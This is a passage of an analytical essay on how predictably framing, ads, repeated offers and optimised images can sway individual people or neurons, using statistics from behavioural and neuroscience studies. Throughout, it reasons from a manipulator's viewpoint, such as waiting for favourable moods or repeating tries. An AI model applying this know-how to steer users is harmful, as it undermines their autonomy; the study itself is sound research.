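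The difference between these cases matters to a manipulator. If answers are fixed, someone who knew enough about a student could tell in advance whether the deaths wording would lead that student to gamble, and could leave alone the students it wouldn't work on or try something else on them. If everyone is alike and noisy, each student given the deaths wording has a 78 percent chance of gambling, and knowing more about the student wouldn't improve the prediction. Telling the cases apart requires repeated answers from the same people.

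### Giving one person both wordings

LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, gave 292 Princeton undergraduates both versions of the disease problem about 50 minutes apart, with other tasks in between and new names for the programmes. Half of the students saw each wording first. Of all the students, 72 percent chose the same option both times, about 21 percent switched in the predicted direction, and about 7 percent switched in the opposite direction.

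The students' first answers suggest that this isn't good evidence that most people are immune to the wording. Of those who saw the lives-saved wording first, 25 percent gambled, compared with 57 percent of those who saw the deaths wording first. By the subtraction used above, this 32-point difference means that at least 32 percent should have switched in the predicted direction, and that these switches should have outnumbered the reverse ones by 32 points, but the actual margin was only 14 points. Random variation in choices alone can't explain the shortfall, because it would add switches in both directions and leave the average difference the same.

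The first answer probably influenced the second. Each student gave one first answer and one second answer, so the 14 points must be the average of the wording's effects on the two. Since the effect on first answers was 32 points, the effect on second answers was about −4. The second wording made practically no difference, and the students still leaned slightly towards the answer that their first wording had favoured. LeBoeuf and Shafir also used a problem about two political candidates, changing which of them represented the status quo. The same calculation gives an effect of 16 points on first answers and about −5 on second answers.

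So the test largely measured how strongly people stick to an earlier answer. This helps explain a finding about need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much people enjoy effortful thinking. Students who scored above the median were consistent more often in the disease problem (79 percent against 65 percent), but the wording affected both groups' first answers about equally. LeBoeuf and Shafir raise this point against a 1998 study by Keith Stanovich and Richard West, which also gave each person both wordings and found that people who avoided framing effects had greater cognitive ability. *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) later reported that framing effects and many other biases were uncorrelated with cognitive ability. *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* (Mandel and Kapler, 2018) reports that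 research on thinking style has mostly found small effects too. A manipulator therefore could not expect to learn much about who is susceptible from how clever or thoughtful people are.

In LeBoeuf and Shafir's study, students who were consistent in one problem were no more likely to be consistent in another. In the disease problem, 72 percent were consistent, and in the candidate problem, 62 percent were. If consistency in the two problems were unrelated, about 45 percent of students would have been consistent in both, and 43 percent were.

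Some people remain inconsistent even after seeing both wordings, though. In *Choices, Values, and Frames*, Kahneman and Tversky (1984) say the effect survives even when the same people answer both versions within minutes. People shown the conflict are typically puzzled. They still want the sure option in one version and the gamble in the other, but they also want their answers to agree.

In a separate study, LeBoeuf and Shafir avoided the memory problem by giving 365 students only one wording of each problem, using up to seven problems. On average, 63 percent of a student's answers were the ones the wording favoured, against the 50 percent expected if wording had no effect. The effect is very reliable for the group, but someone who used the wording to guess individual answers would still be wrong more than a third of the time.

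### Separating lasting differences from noise

When people answer on a scale, the spread of their answers contains some information about individuals. A message that affects everyone equally shifts every rating by the same amount and leaves the spread unchanged. If the spread changes by more than chance would explain, the effect must vary between people.

An unchanged spread is only weak evidence that a message affected everyone equally. Suppose that without the message half of the audience would rate a policy 4 out of 10 and the other half 6, and that with it half give a 5 and half a 7. Everyone might have gone up by one point, or the people at 4 might have gone up to 7 while those at 6 went down to 5. Both cases produce the same ratings. When people choose between two options, comparing the spreads is useless, because the percentage choosing each option already determines the spread.

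A better method is to put each person through both conditions many times, in mixed order. A single comparison can't show whether one person's larger response is a lasting difference or an accident of that trial. If the same people respond more strongly again and again, the difference is probably real. In a simple model with $n$ trials per condition,

$$\text{variance of measured effects} = \text{variance of true effects} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{n},$$

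where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one person's responses from trial to trial. More trials shrink the second term, so what remains is the variation between people.

Psychologists use this method in tasks that people can repeat hundreds of times. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink in which a word appears, and they are slower when the word names a different colour. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, point out that "reliable" has two meanings here. To an experimenter, a reliable effect is one that nearly always replicates and that most participants show. To someone who studies differences between people, a reliable measure is one that ranks them in the same order each time. The usual statistic for this is the intraclass correlation,

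$$ICC=\frac{\text{variance between people}}{\text{variance between people}+\text{error variance}+\text{variance between sessions}}.$$

When people differ little in how strongly they show an effect, the average effect is easier to demonstrate but the individuals are harder to rank. Many well-known effects are therefore easy to replicate but have low reliability when researchers measure the same people twice. *Reliability and statistical power* makes this point about the Stroop effect.

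An invented example shows how much the two meanings can differ. Suppose the conflicting word slows people by 50 milliseconds on average, true effects vary between people with a standard deviation of 15 milliseconds, and single responses vary with a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds. With 240 trials per condition, the number Hedge and colleagues used, the error in one person's measured effect has a standard deviation of about 18 milliseconds. If nothing changes systematically between sessions, the intraclass correlation is only 0.40. Yet in a group of 50 people, the average effect would be about 15 times its standard error, so almost every repetition of the experiment would find it.

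In this example, nearly everyone is slower with the conflicting word, because an effect of zero is more than three standard deviations below the average. A manipulation can therefore have a low intraclass correlation and still work on almost everybody. But the same intraclass correlation of 0.40 could also come from true effects with a standard deviation of 60 milliseconds, measured with only 15 trials per condition. If true effects follow a bell curve, the conflicting word would then speed up about one person in five. The average and the intraclass correlation are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires estimating the variance of the true effects, with enough trials to separate it from noise.

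Tasks like these can be measured more reliably. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks*, with data from over 250 people, found that reliability rose with the number of trials and that some purposes may require more than one session. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes redesigned tasks that gave reliable estimates for individuals in under 100 trials. Neither remedy helps much with the disease problem, because nobody can read it 100 times and still respond to the wording as if it were new.

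### Fifty-nine advertising experiments

Researchers can also repeat an experiment with new people and new messages, and look for groups that respond differently. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, did this during the 2016 American presidential campaign. They ran a randomised experiment every week, 59 in all, testing 49 advertisements on 34,000 people. A common explanation for the small average effects of persuasion is that messages work well only on certain people or in certain circumstances. If so, some of these comparisons should have shown large effects.

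Coppock summarised the results in Political Wire's *Study Finds Political Ads Have Little Persuasive Power* (2020), saying that positive advertisements worked no better than attacks, that Republicans, Democrats and independents responded similarly, and that advertisements in battleground states were not substantially more effective than those elsewhere. This is good evidence against the idea that a small average effect hides a strong effect on one party and an opposite effect on the other. It also suggests that a campaign would gain little by choosing carefully among ready-made advertisements.

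It is weaker evidence about individuals. Holland describes comparing subgroups as a partial check on whether an effect is constant, since different averages disprove this but similar averages only make it more plausible. If an advertisement raised a candidate's support among independents from 50 to 51 percent, the bounds would still allow it to have won over 50 percent of them and driven away 49 percent. That would be an extraordinary coincidence, because such large opposite effects would have to cancel almost exactly in every party and every kind of state, for dozens of advertisements. More modest variation, such as 4 percent won over and 3 percent driven away, needs no such coincidence, and these experiments could easily have missed it. A conversational AI system can also write a message for one viewer or revise it after hearing the viewer's objections, whereas these experiments tested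 finished advertisements on whole audiences.

Later work has also found small effects outside survey experiments. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran a field experiment with digital advertisements that appeared more than 1.1 million times, and found a small effect on the Democratic vote share. They measured vote share by precinct, so their results contain even less information about individual voters.

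Other researchers have found more variation. Sides, Vavreck and a co-author compared the effects of television advertising across levels of office. The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work?* reports that the effects were still small but significantly larger in contests below the top of the ticket, such as House elections. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* argues that research on digital platforms has focused on average effects and often neglected the groups that campaigns target. It cites a large field experiment in which social media campaigns had no average effect but affected turnout differently in particular groups.

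Even a small average effect can matter to a campaign. In *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020), a press release from Yale, Coppock says that the effects were detectable and could decide a close election. A campaign only needs enough extra votes in total and doesn't have to know which voters the ads persuaded.

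## The same person asked the same question twice

A campaign can benefit from small effects across many voters, but someone who wants one person to agree depends on how predictable that person is. Asking someone the disease problem twice reveals little about their predictability, because people remember their first answer. Choices between small gambles are easier to repeat, since one set of prizes and odds looks much like another. Researchers have repeated such choices for more than seventy years and found that people often choose differently when asked again.

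### Offering a gamble again

The statistician Frederick Mosteller and the psychology student Philip Nogee ran one of the first such experiments at Harvard in 1949. According to Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, ten undergraduates and five National Guardsmen began each session with a dollar. The experimenters showed them a hand of poker dice, told them the odds of beating it with one roll of five dice, and offered a prize between 2.5 cents and $5.07. Anyone who took the gamble and failed to beat the hand lost five cents.

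*Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) reports that participants in Mosteller and Nogee's experiment accepted offers more often as the prize grew, along a smooth S-shaped curve. Someone with fixed preferences would instead refuse every prize below a certain amount and accept every prize above it. Mosteller and Nogee therefore defined indifference as choosing each option half of the time when facing the same choice repeatedly. If one option has a higher expected utility, the person should choose it more than half of the time, as *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* (1964) explains. One undergraduate answered so erratically that Mosteller and Nogee could not fit a curve.

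Later experiments counted reversals, in which a person answers the same question differently the second time. In *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, Hey and Orme (1994) gave people 100 choices between pairs of gambles and repeated them on a second occasion. Drawing on this and several similar experiments, Rieskamp and colleagues estimated that people typically reverse about 25 percent of their choices when the gambles have similar average payoffs.

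Some people are much more consistent than others. In *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?* (1999), Hey gave 53 people the same 100 choices between gambles in five sessions. According to Rieskamp and colleagues, participants reversed 11 percent of their choices between the first two sessions and 9 percent between the last two, and individual rates ranged from 1 to 21 percent. Only one person gave identical answers throughout the last three sessions. Participants couldn't answer "no preference", so some reversals may have come from people who didn't care which gamble they got.

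In all these experiments, people may have reversed an answer because they had forgotten it. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) tested this with 80 students in Los Angeles. In one part, the students answered ten questions three times each, in the same form, far apart and without warning. In another, they answered seven of those questions three times in a row, and the experimenters told them about the repetition beforehand. The computer picked one round at random for payment, so nobody could be paid for more than one answer.

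Some questions had an obviously better option, but four "hard" ones did not. In one of these, the first lottery paid 10 or 90 tokens with equal chances, and the second paid 32, 45, 45 or 56 tokens depending on the roll of a four-sided die. Of the 80 students, 90 percent changed their answer to at least one question when the repetitions were far apart, and 71 percent did so even when the repetitions were in a row.

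Those percentages count people, so they aren't directly comparable with the 25 percent above, but they can be converted. If someone answers a two-option question three times and the answers are mixed, they split two to one, so two of the three possible pairs of answers show a reversal. On the average hard question, about 46 percent of students gave mixed answers when the repetitions were far apart, so the reversal rate was about 30 percent. The rate was about 27 percent when the repetitions were in a row, and about 1 percent on the six other questions. People are therefore more consistent on some questions than on others, and someone trying to steer a choice with an obvious best answer faces strong resistance but little random variation in people's answers.

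### How a push changes the odds

The S-shaped curve fits a simple model that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who in 1927 studied how people compare sensations such as the brightness of two lights. In a random utility model, the value that a person attaches to each option varies from one occasion to the next, and the person picks whichever option has the higher value at the time. Let $v$ be the average advantage of option A over option B, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of that advantage across occasions. If the variation follows a bell curve,

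$$P(\text{choose A})=\Phi(v/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of the bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations. The odds of error for a classifier with added noise, as in randomised smoothing, follow the same formula.

A manipulation in favour of A adds something to $v$. The effect on the odds depends on how large the push is compared with $\sigma$, and on where the person started:

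| Push towards A | Chance of choosing A, starting from indifference | Chance of choosing A, starting one $\sigma$ opposed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 16% |
| $0.5\sigma$ | 69% | 31% |
| $1\sigma$ | 84% | 50% |
| $1.64\sigma$ | 95% | 74% |
| $2.64\sigma$ | 99.6% | 95% |

The same push of one $\sigma$ therefore adds 34 percentage points in either column, but it would add only 14 for someone who already chose A 84 percent of the time or who started two $\sigma$ opposed to A. Treatment effects can differ a good deal between people even if the manipulation moves everyone equally far on the underlying scale.

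Noise determines how strong a push a reliable manipulation needs, and it limits reliability only if the manipulator can't push that hard. Mosteller and Nogee could have made any of their participants accept almost every time by raising the prize. If someone accepted half the time at 10 cents and 84 percent of the time at 12 cents, $\sigma$ would be worth 2 cents, and a prize of 13.3 cents would bring the rate to 95 percent. But that would be a bribe, which the unwritten rules of a framing experiment exclude. Someone who may change only the wording is limited to the push that wording can give.

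In the disease problem, the share of Tversky and Kahneman's students who gambled rose from 28 percent with the lives-saved wording to 78 percent with the deaths wording. If the students were all alike, the model puts that push at roughly $1.35\sigma$. Getting 95 percent of them to gamble would have taken a push about two-thirds larger.

Suppose students' average preferences differ from one another by as much as one student's preference varies between occasions. Producing the same group figures would then take a push of about $1.9\sigma$, because part of the spread it has to overcome lies between students. Under the deaths wording, a typical student would gamble 86 percent of the time. A student who leans towards the sure option by one standard deviation more than average would gamble 54 percent of the time, and one who leans as far the other way would gamble 98 percent of the time. A manipulator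 who could tell these students apart would know which of them would almost certainly gamble under the deaths wording.

The model makes an important error if $\sigma$ is the same for every pair of options. Rieskamp and colleagues describe three gambles with nearly the same average payoff. A gives a 29 percent chance of $3, B a 5 percent chance of $17.50, and C a 9 percent chance of $9.70. People preferred A to B in 59 percent of cases and B to C in 72 percent. With a common $\sigma$, A's average advantage would be $0.23\sigma$ over B and B's would be $0.58\sigma$ over C. A's advantage over C would then be $0.81\sigma$, so people should prefer A to C in 79 percent of cases, but they did so in 51 percent.

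Rieskamp and colleagues discuss the explanation that B and C have similar odds, which makes the difference between their prizes stand out. People have clearer preferences between options that are easy to compare than between options that are good in different ways. Agranov and Ortoleva similarly found that the gap in average payoff between two lotteries explained little about which questions people answered inconsistently. In one of their questions the gap was only half a token, but one lottery paid at least as much as the other on every roll, and 94 percent of students gave the same answer all three times. A manipulator might therefore gain as much by making two options easier to compare, which lowers $\sigma$, as by making one of them more attractive. But lowering $\sigma$ has no effect if a person is exactly indifferent, because they still choose each option half of the time.

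### Why answers vary

The model contains no reason for the variation, and different reasons would leave a manipulator with different opportunities. One possibility is that people compute values imprecisely. Agranov and Ortoleva represent this view with the drift diffusion model, in which a person gathers evidence step by step before choosing:

$$X(t)=X(t-1)+\alpha\,(u(A)-u(B))+\varepsilon(t)$$

The running total $X$ starts at zero. Each step adds a small amount proportional to the real difference in value, $u(A)-u(B)$, plus a random error $\varepsilon$ with a standard deviation of 1. The person chooses A when the total passes a threshold $b$ and B when it passes $-b$. Suppose A's advantage adds 0.1 per step. With a threshold of 5, the person picks A about three-quarters of the time. Raising the threshold to 15 increases that to about 95 percent, but the decision takes five or six times as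 long. If this process produces the noise, hurrying people makes their choices less predictable, and nobody could predict the remaining errors without observing the mental computation.

The announced repetitions are hard to reconcile with this account. Students took a median of seven seconds to answer a hard question the first time and two seconds for each of the next two repetitions, about as long as it takes to move the mouse and click. They evidently didn't weigh the lotteries again, yet many still changed their answers.

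Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that most of the switching was deliberate. At the end, they asked students why they had given different answers in the announced repetitions. Two assistants classified the replies and agreed on those of 52 students who had switched. Of these students, 79 percent said they had switched on purpose, mostly to hedge or diversify, and six said they had changed their minds. In some rounds students could also pay one token to let a simulated coin decide, and 29 percent did so at least once. Someone whose preference merely fluctuated would have no reason to pay for the coin, since at any moment one of the two lotteries would look at least as good to them.

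People also switched answers when the stakes were larger and when the choices did not involve lotteries. When 26 students at the California Institute of Technology answered one of the hard questions three times in a row for ten times the money, half of them gave mixed answers. In other groups, 34 percent did so when choosing between payments at different dates, and 42 percent when dividing money between themselves and two other people.

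It is less clear how far this applies to everyday decisions. Telling participants about the three repetitions may give them the idea of varying their answers, and people's explanations of their own behaviour are not always accurate. Agranov and Ortoleva also acknowledge that their test assumes preferences stay the same between consecutive questions. If preferences fluctuate between them, ordinary random utility could produce the same switching. But when Agranov and Ortoleva offered participants the option to randomise in every question, in *Ranges of Randomization*, most took it in most questions. Their review *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (2022) reports that the desire to randomise is correlated across different kinds of decisions and related to inconsistent choice.

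The third possibility is that the choice depends on something the researcher has not measured, such as mood, recent information or company. Someone who measured it could then predict choices that look like noise to others. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, tested whether question order was such a factor, since earlier questions can influence how people judge later ones. In their first experiment, participants answered the same 50 questions four times, alternating between two fixed orders. After the researchers excluded inattentive participants and three questions with an obvious answer, any two of a person's answers to the same question agreed 80.7 percent of the time. Keeping the questions in the same order made no difference to this rate.

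That rules out one external cause but leaves many others. Agreement was lower when the two answers were farther apart in the session, which could reflect either a slow drift in some state of the person or fading memory. Agreement also rose with practice. Spicer and colleagues found that answers did not move towards the gambles with the higher average payoff or expected utility, which they should have done if practice merely removed errors. Instead, people increasingly followed simple rules of thumb, and a person's rule predicted their answers better as the session went on.

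If unmeasured states are important, timing can replace part of the push. Suppose a person is indifferent on average, and half of the variance in their preference comes from a mood that the manipulator can observe. The mood and the remaining variation then each have a standard deviation of $0.71\sigma$. When the mood favours A by one of its standard deviations, the person chooses A with probability $\Phi(0.71/0.71)$, or 84 percent, without any push. A push of $0.46\sigma$ raises this to 95 percent, whereas a manipulator who can't see the mood needs $1.64\sigma$. A mood at least this favourable occurs on about one occasion in six, so the manipulator would have to be able to wait for one.

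### How predictable a single choice can be

The agreement between repeated answers also limits how well anyone could predict them without such observations. If a person has a fixed chance of choosing A each time a question comes up, the best possible guess is whichever answer is more likely. Let $a$ be the rate at which two answers to the same question agree. When answers are independent from one occasion to the next, the accuracy of the best guess must lie in the range

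$$a\;\le\;\text{accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

The lower limit applies if people are certain about some questions and answer the rest at random, and the upper limit applies if every question is equally noisy. The agreement rate of 80.7 percent in the experiment by Spicer and colleagues gives a ceiling between 81 and 89 percent. A reversal rate of 25 percent gives a ceiling between 75 and 85 percent. These ceilings are for questions without an obvious answer. For the six easier questions that Agranov and Ortoleva used, the ceiling would be about 99 percent.

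To come close to the ceiling, a forecaster must know each person's probabilities, which are hard to learn. Wilcox, in *Predicting Risky Choices Out-of-Context*, simulated people whose attitudes to risk never changed and who made choices like those in the experiment by Orme and Hey. He estimated each simulated person's preferences from 100 choices and used the estimates to predict how often that person would take the safer gamble in 50 new choices with different prizes. The true probabilities would have explained 60 to 70 percent of the variation between people, but the estimates explained barely 10 percent, even though he fitted the same model that had generated the choices. Predictions based on how often each person had picked the safer gamble before were much better.

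The simulation failed because it had too little data, since the simulated people were perfectly stable. Wilcox suggests that demographic, personality and cognitive measures may soon allow more precise estimates of an individual's risk attitudes. Estimates could also improve with far more than 100 choices from each person, provided that the person's preferences stayed the same throughout.

A manipulator who tries to improve a wording by testing it on one person has the same difficulty. Suppose the person has a 50 percent chance of giving the desired answer to one version and a 69 percent chance with another, which adds a push of half a $\sigma$. The manipulator would need about 100 independent answers to each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. An attacker who can read a classifier's exact scores can compare two altered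 images with one query each.

### Ten tries

Repeated attempts can also make up for a weak manipulation if the manipulator needs to succeed only once. With a 30 percent chance per try, ten independent tries succeed at least once with probability $1-0.7^{10}$, or 97 percent. But a manipulation that works on 30 percent of people the first time might work every time on those people and never on the others. Ten tries would then succeed with 30 percent of people, the same as one.

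Most real groups probably fall between these extremes. If person $i$ yields with probability $p_i$ on each try, the share of people who yield at least once in $K$ tries is

$$1-\text{average of }(1-p_i)^K.$$

In the mixed group below, half of the people yield 10 percent of the time and the other half 50 percent, so the average for one try is again 30 percent:

| Number of tries | Everyone yields 30% of the time | Mixed group | Three in ten always yield |
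|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 47% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 57% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 83% | 30% |

Telling the three groups apart takes a second try on the people who resisted the first. The second try succeeds with 30 percent of those people in the first group, 24 percent in the mixed group and none in the last. Companies that send repeated phishing tests to the same employees collect this kind of data.

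Even these calculations assume that a person treats each try as new. In LeBoeuf and Shafir's experiment, people mostly kept to their first answer when given the second wording. If someone who has refused once refuses again to be consistent, later tries succeed less often than the formula implies. Deliberate randomising has the opposite effect. Someone who means to give each option a turn will choose the manipulator's option at least once in three tries, whereas three independent tries with a 30 percent chance each would all fail about a third of the time.

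Repeated tries can in principle replace a much stronger push. A person who starts two $\sigma$ opposed yields about 2 percent of the time. Raising that to 95 percent in a single try would take a push of $3.64\sigma$, but about 130 independent tries with no push would give the same chance of at least one success. Noise hurts a manipulator who needs the person to comply every time. If a person has a 30 percent chance of yielding on each independent try, the probability of ten successes in a row is about 6 in a million. If instead three people in ten always yield, those three will comply on all ten tries.

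## Images designed to drive chosen neurons

A manipulator who sees only a person's choices learns very little from each one. Electrodes in the brain can provide much more, and neuroscientists have used them to run something close to a gradient attack on monkeys. They pick a few neurons, compute an image that should make those neurons fire more, and check whether it does.

Most of this work concerns the ventral stream, the chain of brain areas that primates use to recognise objects. V1, at the start, responds mainly to edges and fine patterns. V4 is in the middle, and the inferior temporal cortex (IT) is at the end. Artificial networks trained to classify photographs contain units that respond somewhat like the neurons in these areas, so a network can serve as a surrogate for part of the brain.

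### A surrogate fitted to one animal

The researchers first show the animal ordinary pictures and record how strongly each neural site responds. A site is one electrode contact, which often picks up several neighbouring neurons. They then fit a model that predicts each site's response as a weighted sum of the activity of units in an image network. They use the gradient of the predicted response to optimise new images, show these to the same animal, and record from the same sites. In classifier terms, this is a transfer attack that uses a surrogate model fitted to one individual.

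Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, used this procedure on V4. Their images pushed the activity of chosen sites beyond what natural images produced. They could also control sites fairly independently, even sites that respond to overlapping parts of the visual field, though they describe the control as "not yet perfect". *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, which reuses the recordings, reports that they came from three macaques and that the analyses used each site's average response over 31 to 51 presentations of an image. The images were synthetic patterns rather than slightly altered photographs, so the attack was limited only by what a screen can display.

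Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, searched for images that drive chosen neurons without fitting a model of those neurons. They used a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture. A genetic algorithm tries many lists, keeps those whose pictures make the neuron fire most, recombines and slightly alters them, and repeats the process. This is a black-box attack in which each query consists of showing a picture and recording the neuron's response. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, evaluated the method extensively on units in artificial networks, because tests on that scale would be impractical on real neurons.

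This kind of search can work with very noisy scores, which matters because a neuron's response to the same image varies from one presentation to the next, as a person's choices do. In the later evolution experiments described in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, monkeys saw each image only once, for a tenth of a second, and the image's score was the firing rate during that presentation. The search can tolerate this noise because it compares many pictures at a time. Suppose 20 of the 40 pictures in a generation share a feature that raises firing by half the standard deviation of the noise. A picture with the feature would outscore one without it 64 percent of the time, but the group with the feature would have the higher average score 94 percent of the time.

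Both methods make new pictures, whereas an adversarial example is usually a small change to an existing one. In *Adversarially trained neural representations are already as robust as biological neural representations*, Guo and colleagues (2022) tested such changes on single neurons in IT and found that they affected the neurons about as much as units in adversarially trained networks. Single neurons therefore don't seem to have any protection that would explain why people are harder to fool than classifiers. But the comparison concerns the activity of neurons and units, and a large change in one neuron may not affect what the animal sees.

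### Two days with three macaques

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed test of precise control in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*. They aimed to shift the activity of a group of IT sites in a chosen direction while otherwise keeping it as the original photograph would have made it. The simplest such goal is to raise the activity of one site without changing that of its neighbours.

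On the first day, a monkey saw 10,000 to 11,000 photographs twice each while electrodes recorded from its IT cortex. The researchers selected about ten sites that responded consistently. Overnight, they fitted a model, based on an adversarially trained network, to those sites. They then used projected gradient descent, typically with 5,000 steps, to alter photographs that they had not used in the fitting. On the second day, the same monkey saw the original and altered photographs in random order. The main results come from six such experiments in three monkeys.

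Gaziv and colleagues express activity in units of $\sigma$, the standard deviation of a site's average responses to different natural images. About $4\sigma$ covers the range from a site's weakest to its strongest natural response. If $\vec\Delta$ is the change in the activity of $n$ sites when the altered photograph replaces the original, and $\hat u$ is the intended direction, then

$$\text{intended effect}=\vec\Delta\cdot\hat u,\qquad \text{side effect}=\frac{\|\vec\Delta-(\vec\Delta\cdot\hat u)\,\hat u\|}{\sqrt{n-1}}.$$

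The program raised the first quantity as far as it could while keeping the second, the predicted effect on other recorded neurons, within a budget of 0.1 to $0.5\sigma$. The budget did not limit the change to the pixels, but Gaziv and colleagues call the changes nearly imperceptible on visual inspection.

In one experiment with seven sites and 50 photographs, the researchers targeted three of the sites in turn. Average responses at those sites rose by 5.4, 3.8 and $3.5\sigma$, while the other sites mostly changed little. The first site produced between 54 and 294 spikes per second for the original photographs and an average of 514 for the altered ones. The third site's average rose to 152, still below its strongest natural response of 164, so a large shift in units of $\sigma$ doesn't always take a neuron outside its normal range.

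In four more experiments, the target directions involved several of ten sites at once. The typical intended effect was $2.7\sigma$, about 2.6 times the side effect for individual images. When the researchers averaged the changes over all images before calculating the side effect, the ratio rose to 4.9, because the unwanted changes pointed in different directions for different images and partly cancelled out. If later brain areas combine information over a second or two, they might benefit from the same cancellation.

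Dividing by $\sqrt{n-1}$ makes the side effect an average per unintended direction. With ten sites there are nine such directions, so the total unintended movement for a single image is three times the reported figure, or about $3\sigma$. The group's activity therefore moved roughly as far away from the intended line as along it. This is still impressive, since an undirected change of the same size would be spread over all ten directions, but the control is less precise than the ratio of 2.6 may suggest.

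The choice of targets also raised the average somewhat. The fitted model predicted that some directions would be much easier than others, and in three of the four experiments Gaziv and colleagues tested the eight easiest of 637 candidates and the two hardest. The order measured in the monkeys' neurons largely matched the prediction, so someone with such a model could tell in advance which goals are worth attempting.

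### Why the effect fell short of the prediction

The model generally predicted a larger intended effect and smaller side effects than the recordings showed. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that each animal may have peculiarities that no single network captures, that the network may describe the ventral stream in general incorrectly, or that the network may have been poorly fitted to the recorded sites.

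They examined poor fit in a simulation in which units from the network itself stood in for the monkey's neurons. The network therefore described the target perfectly, and only the weights linking it to the recorded sites had to be learned. Even with as many training images as ImageNet contains, the ratio of intended effect to side effect was five times lower than predicted. An imperfect fit can therefore cause a large shortfall by itself. The optimiser searches for images with extreme predicted effects, and these are likely to include images for which the model overestimates the effect.

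Gaziv and colleagues used only a fitted model to test whether one fixed pattern, added to every photograph, could produce the intended effect. As they increased the penalty for using different perturbations on different photographs, the predicted effect fell to zero. No monkey saw such a pattern. By contrast, universal patterns can fool undefended classifiers on most images, but they only have to produce some wrong label. Here the pattern had to move neural activity in one particular direction with few side effects. The fitted model was also built on a network trained to resist attacks.

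If the prediction is right, an attacker has to know what the animal is about to look at. One experiment tried to approximate natural viewing by showing eight crops from a snapshot one after another, each for about 180 milliseconds, as if the eyes were moving around the scene. The altered crops produced an average effect of $2.9\sigma$, and the changes across eleven target directions, plotted side by side, formed a recognisable MIT logo. But the order of the crops was fixed in advance, whereas with a freely moving eye the program would have to predict or capture each view and compute its perturbation before the eye moved on.

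### Forty presentations and one

All of these figures are averages. Gaziv and colleagues showed each image 45 times in the seven-site experiment, about 40 times in the four ten-site experiments, and 25 times in the experiment with the logo. Averaging removes most of the random variation in a neuron's response, but that variation is present when an animal sees an image only once.

The paper's criterion for including a site gives an idea of how much variation this removes. A site qualified if its responses to single presentations of the same images had a correlation of at least 0.3 (0.4 for some animals). This works like the intraclass correlation, with images in place of people, so a correlation of $r$ implies that the noise has a standard deviation of

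$$\tau=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{r}}.$$

For a site at the cutoff of 0.3, the noise on one presentation has a standard deviation of about $1.5\sigma$. Averaging over 40 presentations reduces this to $0.24\sigma$. A shift of $2.7\sigma$ is nearly eight times the standard deviation of the difference between two such averages, so it would almost never disappear by chance.

If the monkey sees the original and the altered photograph once each, the difference between the two responses has a standard deviation of about $2.2\sigma$. Assuming normally distributed noise of the same size for both images, the altered photograph produces the stronger response in 89 percent of pairs. At a more reliable site, with a correlation of 0.5, it would do so in 97 percent. The effect would show up in most single viewings, but the published averages make it look much more certain than any one viewing would.

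Noise also affects the sites that the attacker doesn't want to change. Gaziv and colleagues subtract an estimate of this noise from their measure of side effects, which is right for measuring the image's own effect. On a single viewing, however, the noise at an untargeted site near the cutoff would usually be larger than the side effect.

The rest of the brain may average across many neurons rather than across repeated presentations. If 40 neurons respond similarly and their noise is independent, averaging their responses to a single glance is as precise as averaging one neuron's responses to 40 presentations. But neighbouring neurons tend to share some of their noise, which makes averaging less effective. Recordings from ten sites also can't show whether the perturbation changed the responses of the many similar, unrecorded neurons.

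### People in scanners

Researchers rarely have electrodes in a healthy person's brain, so work on people relies on coarser measurements such as functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels, each containing a very large number of neurons. *NeuroVolve* (Chen, Jamison and colleagues, 2025) used recordings from eight people who had each seen 9,000 to 10,000 photographs in a scanner. For each person, the researchers fitted a model that predicts brain responses from an embedding, a list of numbers summarising an image's content. Their program adjusts the embedding to raise the predicted response of a chosen brain region, then turns the result into a picture.

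The program made 1,000 pictures for each of the six visual regions in each of the eight people. The 50 best pictures for one person resembled each other more than they resembled the best pictures for other people, even though all the searches began from the same photographs. In the region that responds to faces, for example, two people's pictures showed young children and another's showed groups of adults. Chen and colleagues scored the pictures with a second model that had not guided the search, which guards against errors specific to the first. But both models learned from the same person's recordings, and the eight people never saw the pictures made for them.

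Chen and colleagues ran the live test on six new people, using pictures that were not tailored to each person. They averaged the models of the original eight participants and made 65 pictures to raise activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, and 65 to lower it. The pictures meant to raise activity were mostly expressive faces, and they produced higher amygdala responses than the neutral photographs from which the search had started. The pictures meant to lower activity were mostly buildings and vehicles. They produced lower responses than the neutral photographs, but the difference was not significant.

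However, the 65 optimised pictures raised amygdala activity only about as much as the 65 ordinary photographs, out of 72,000, with the highest predicted response ($p=0.87$ for the difference). Both sets also significantly changed the activity of 63 of 378 brain regions in the same direction, so the effect extended well beyond the amygdala. Chen and colleagues ran their tests on responses averaged across the six people, so the results give little information about how reliably a picture affected any one person.

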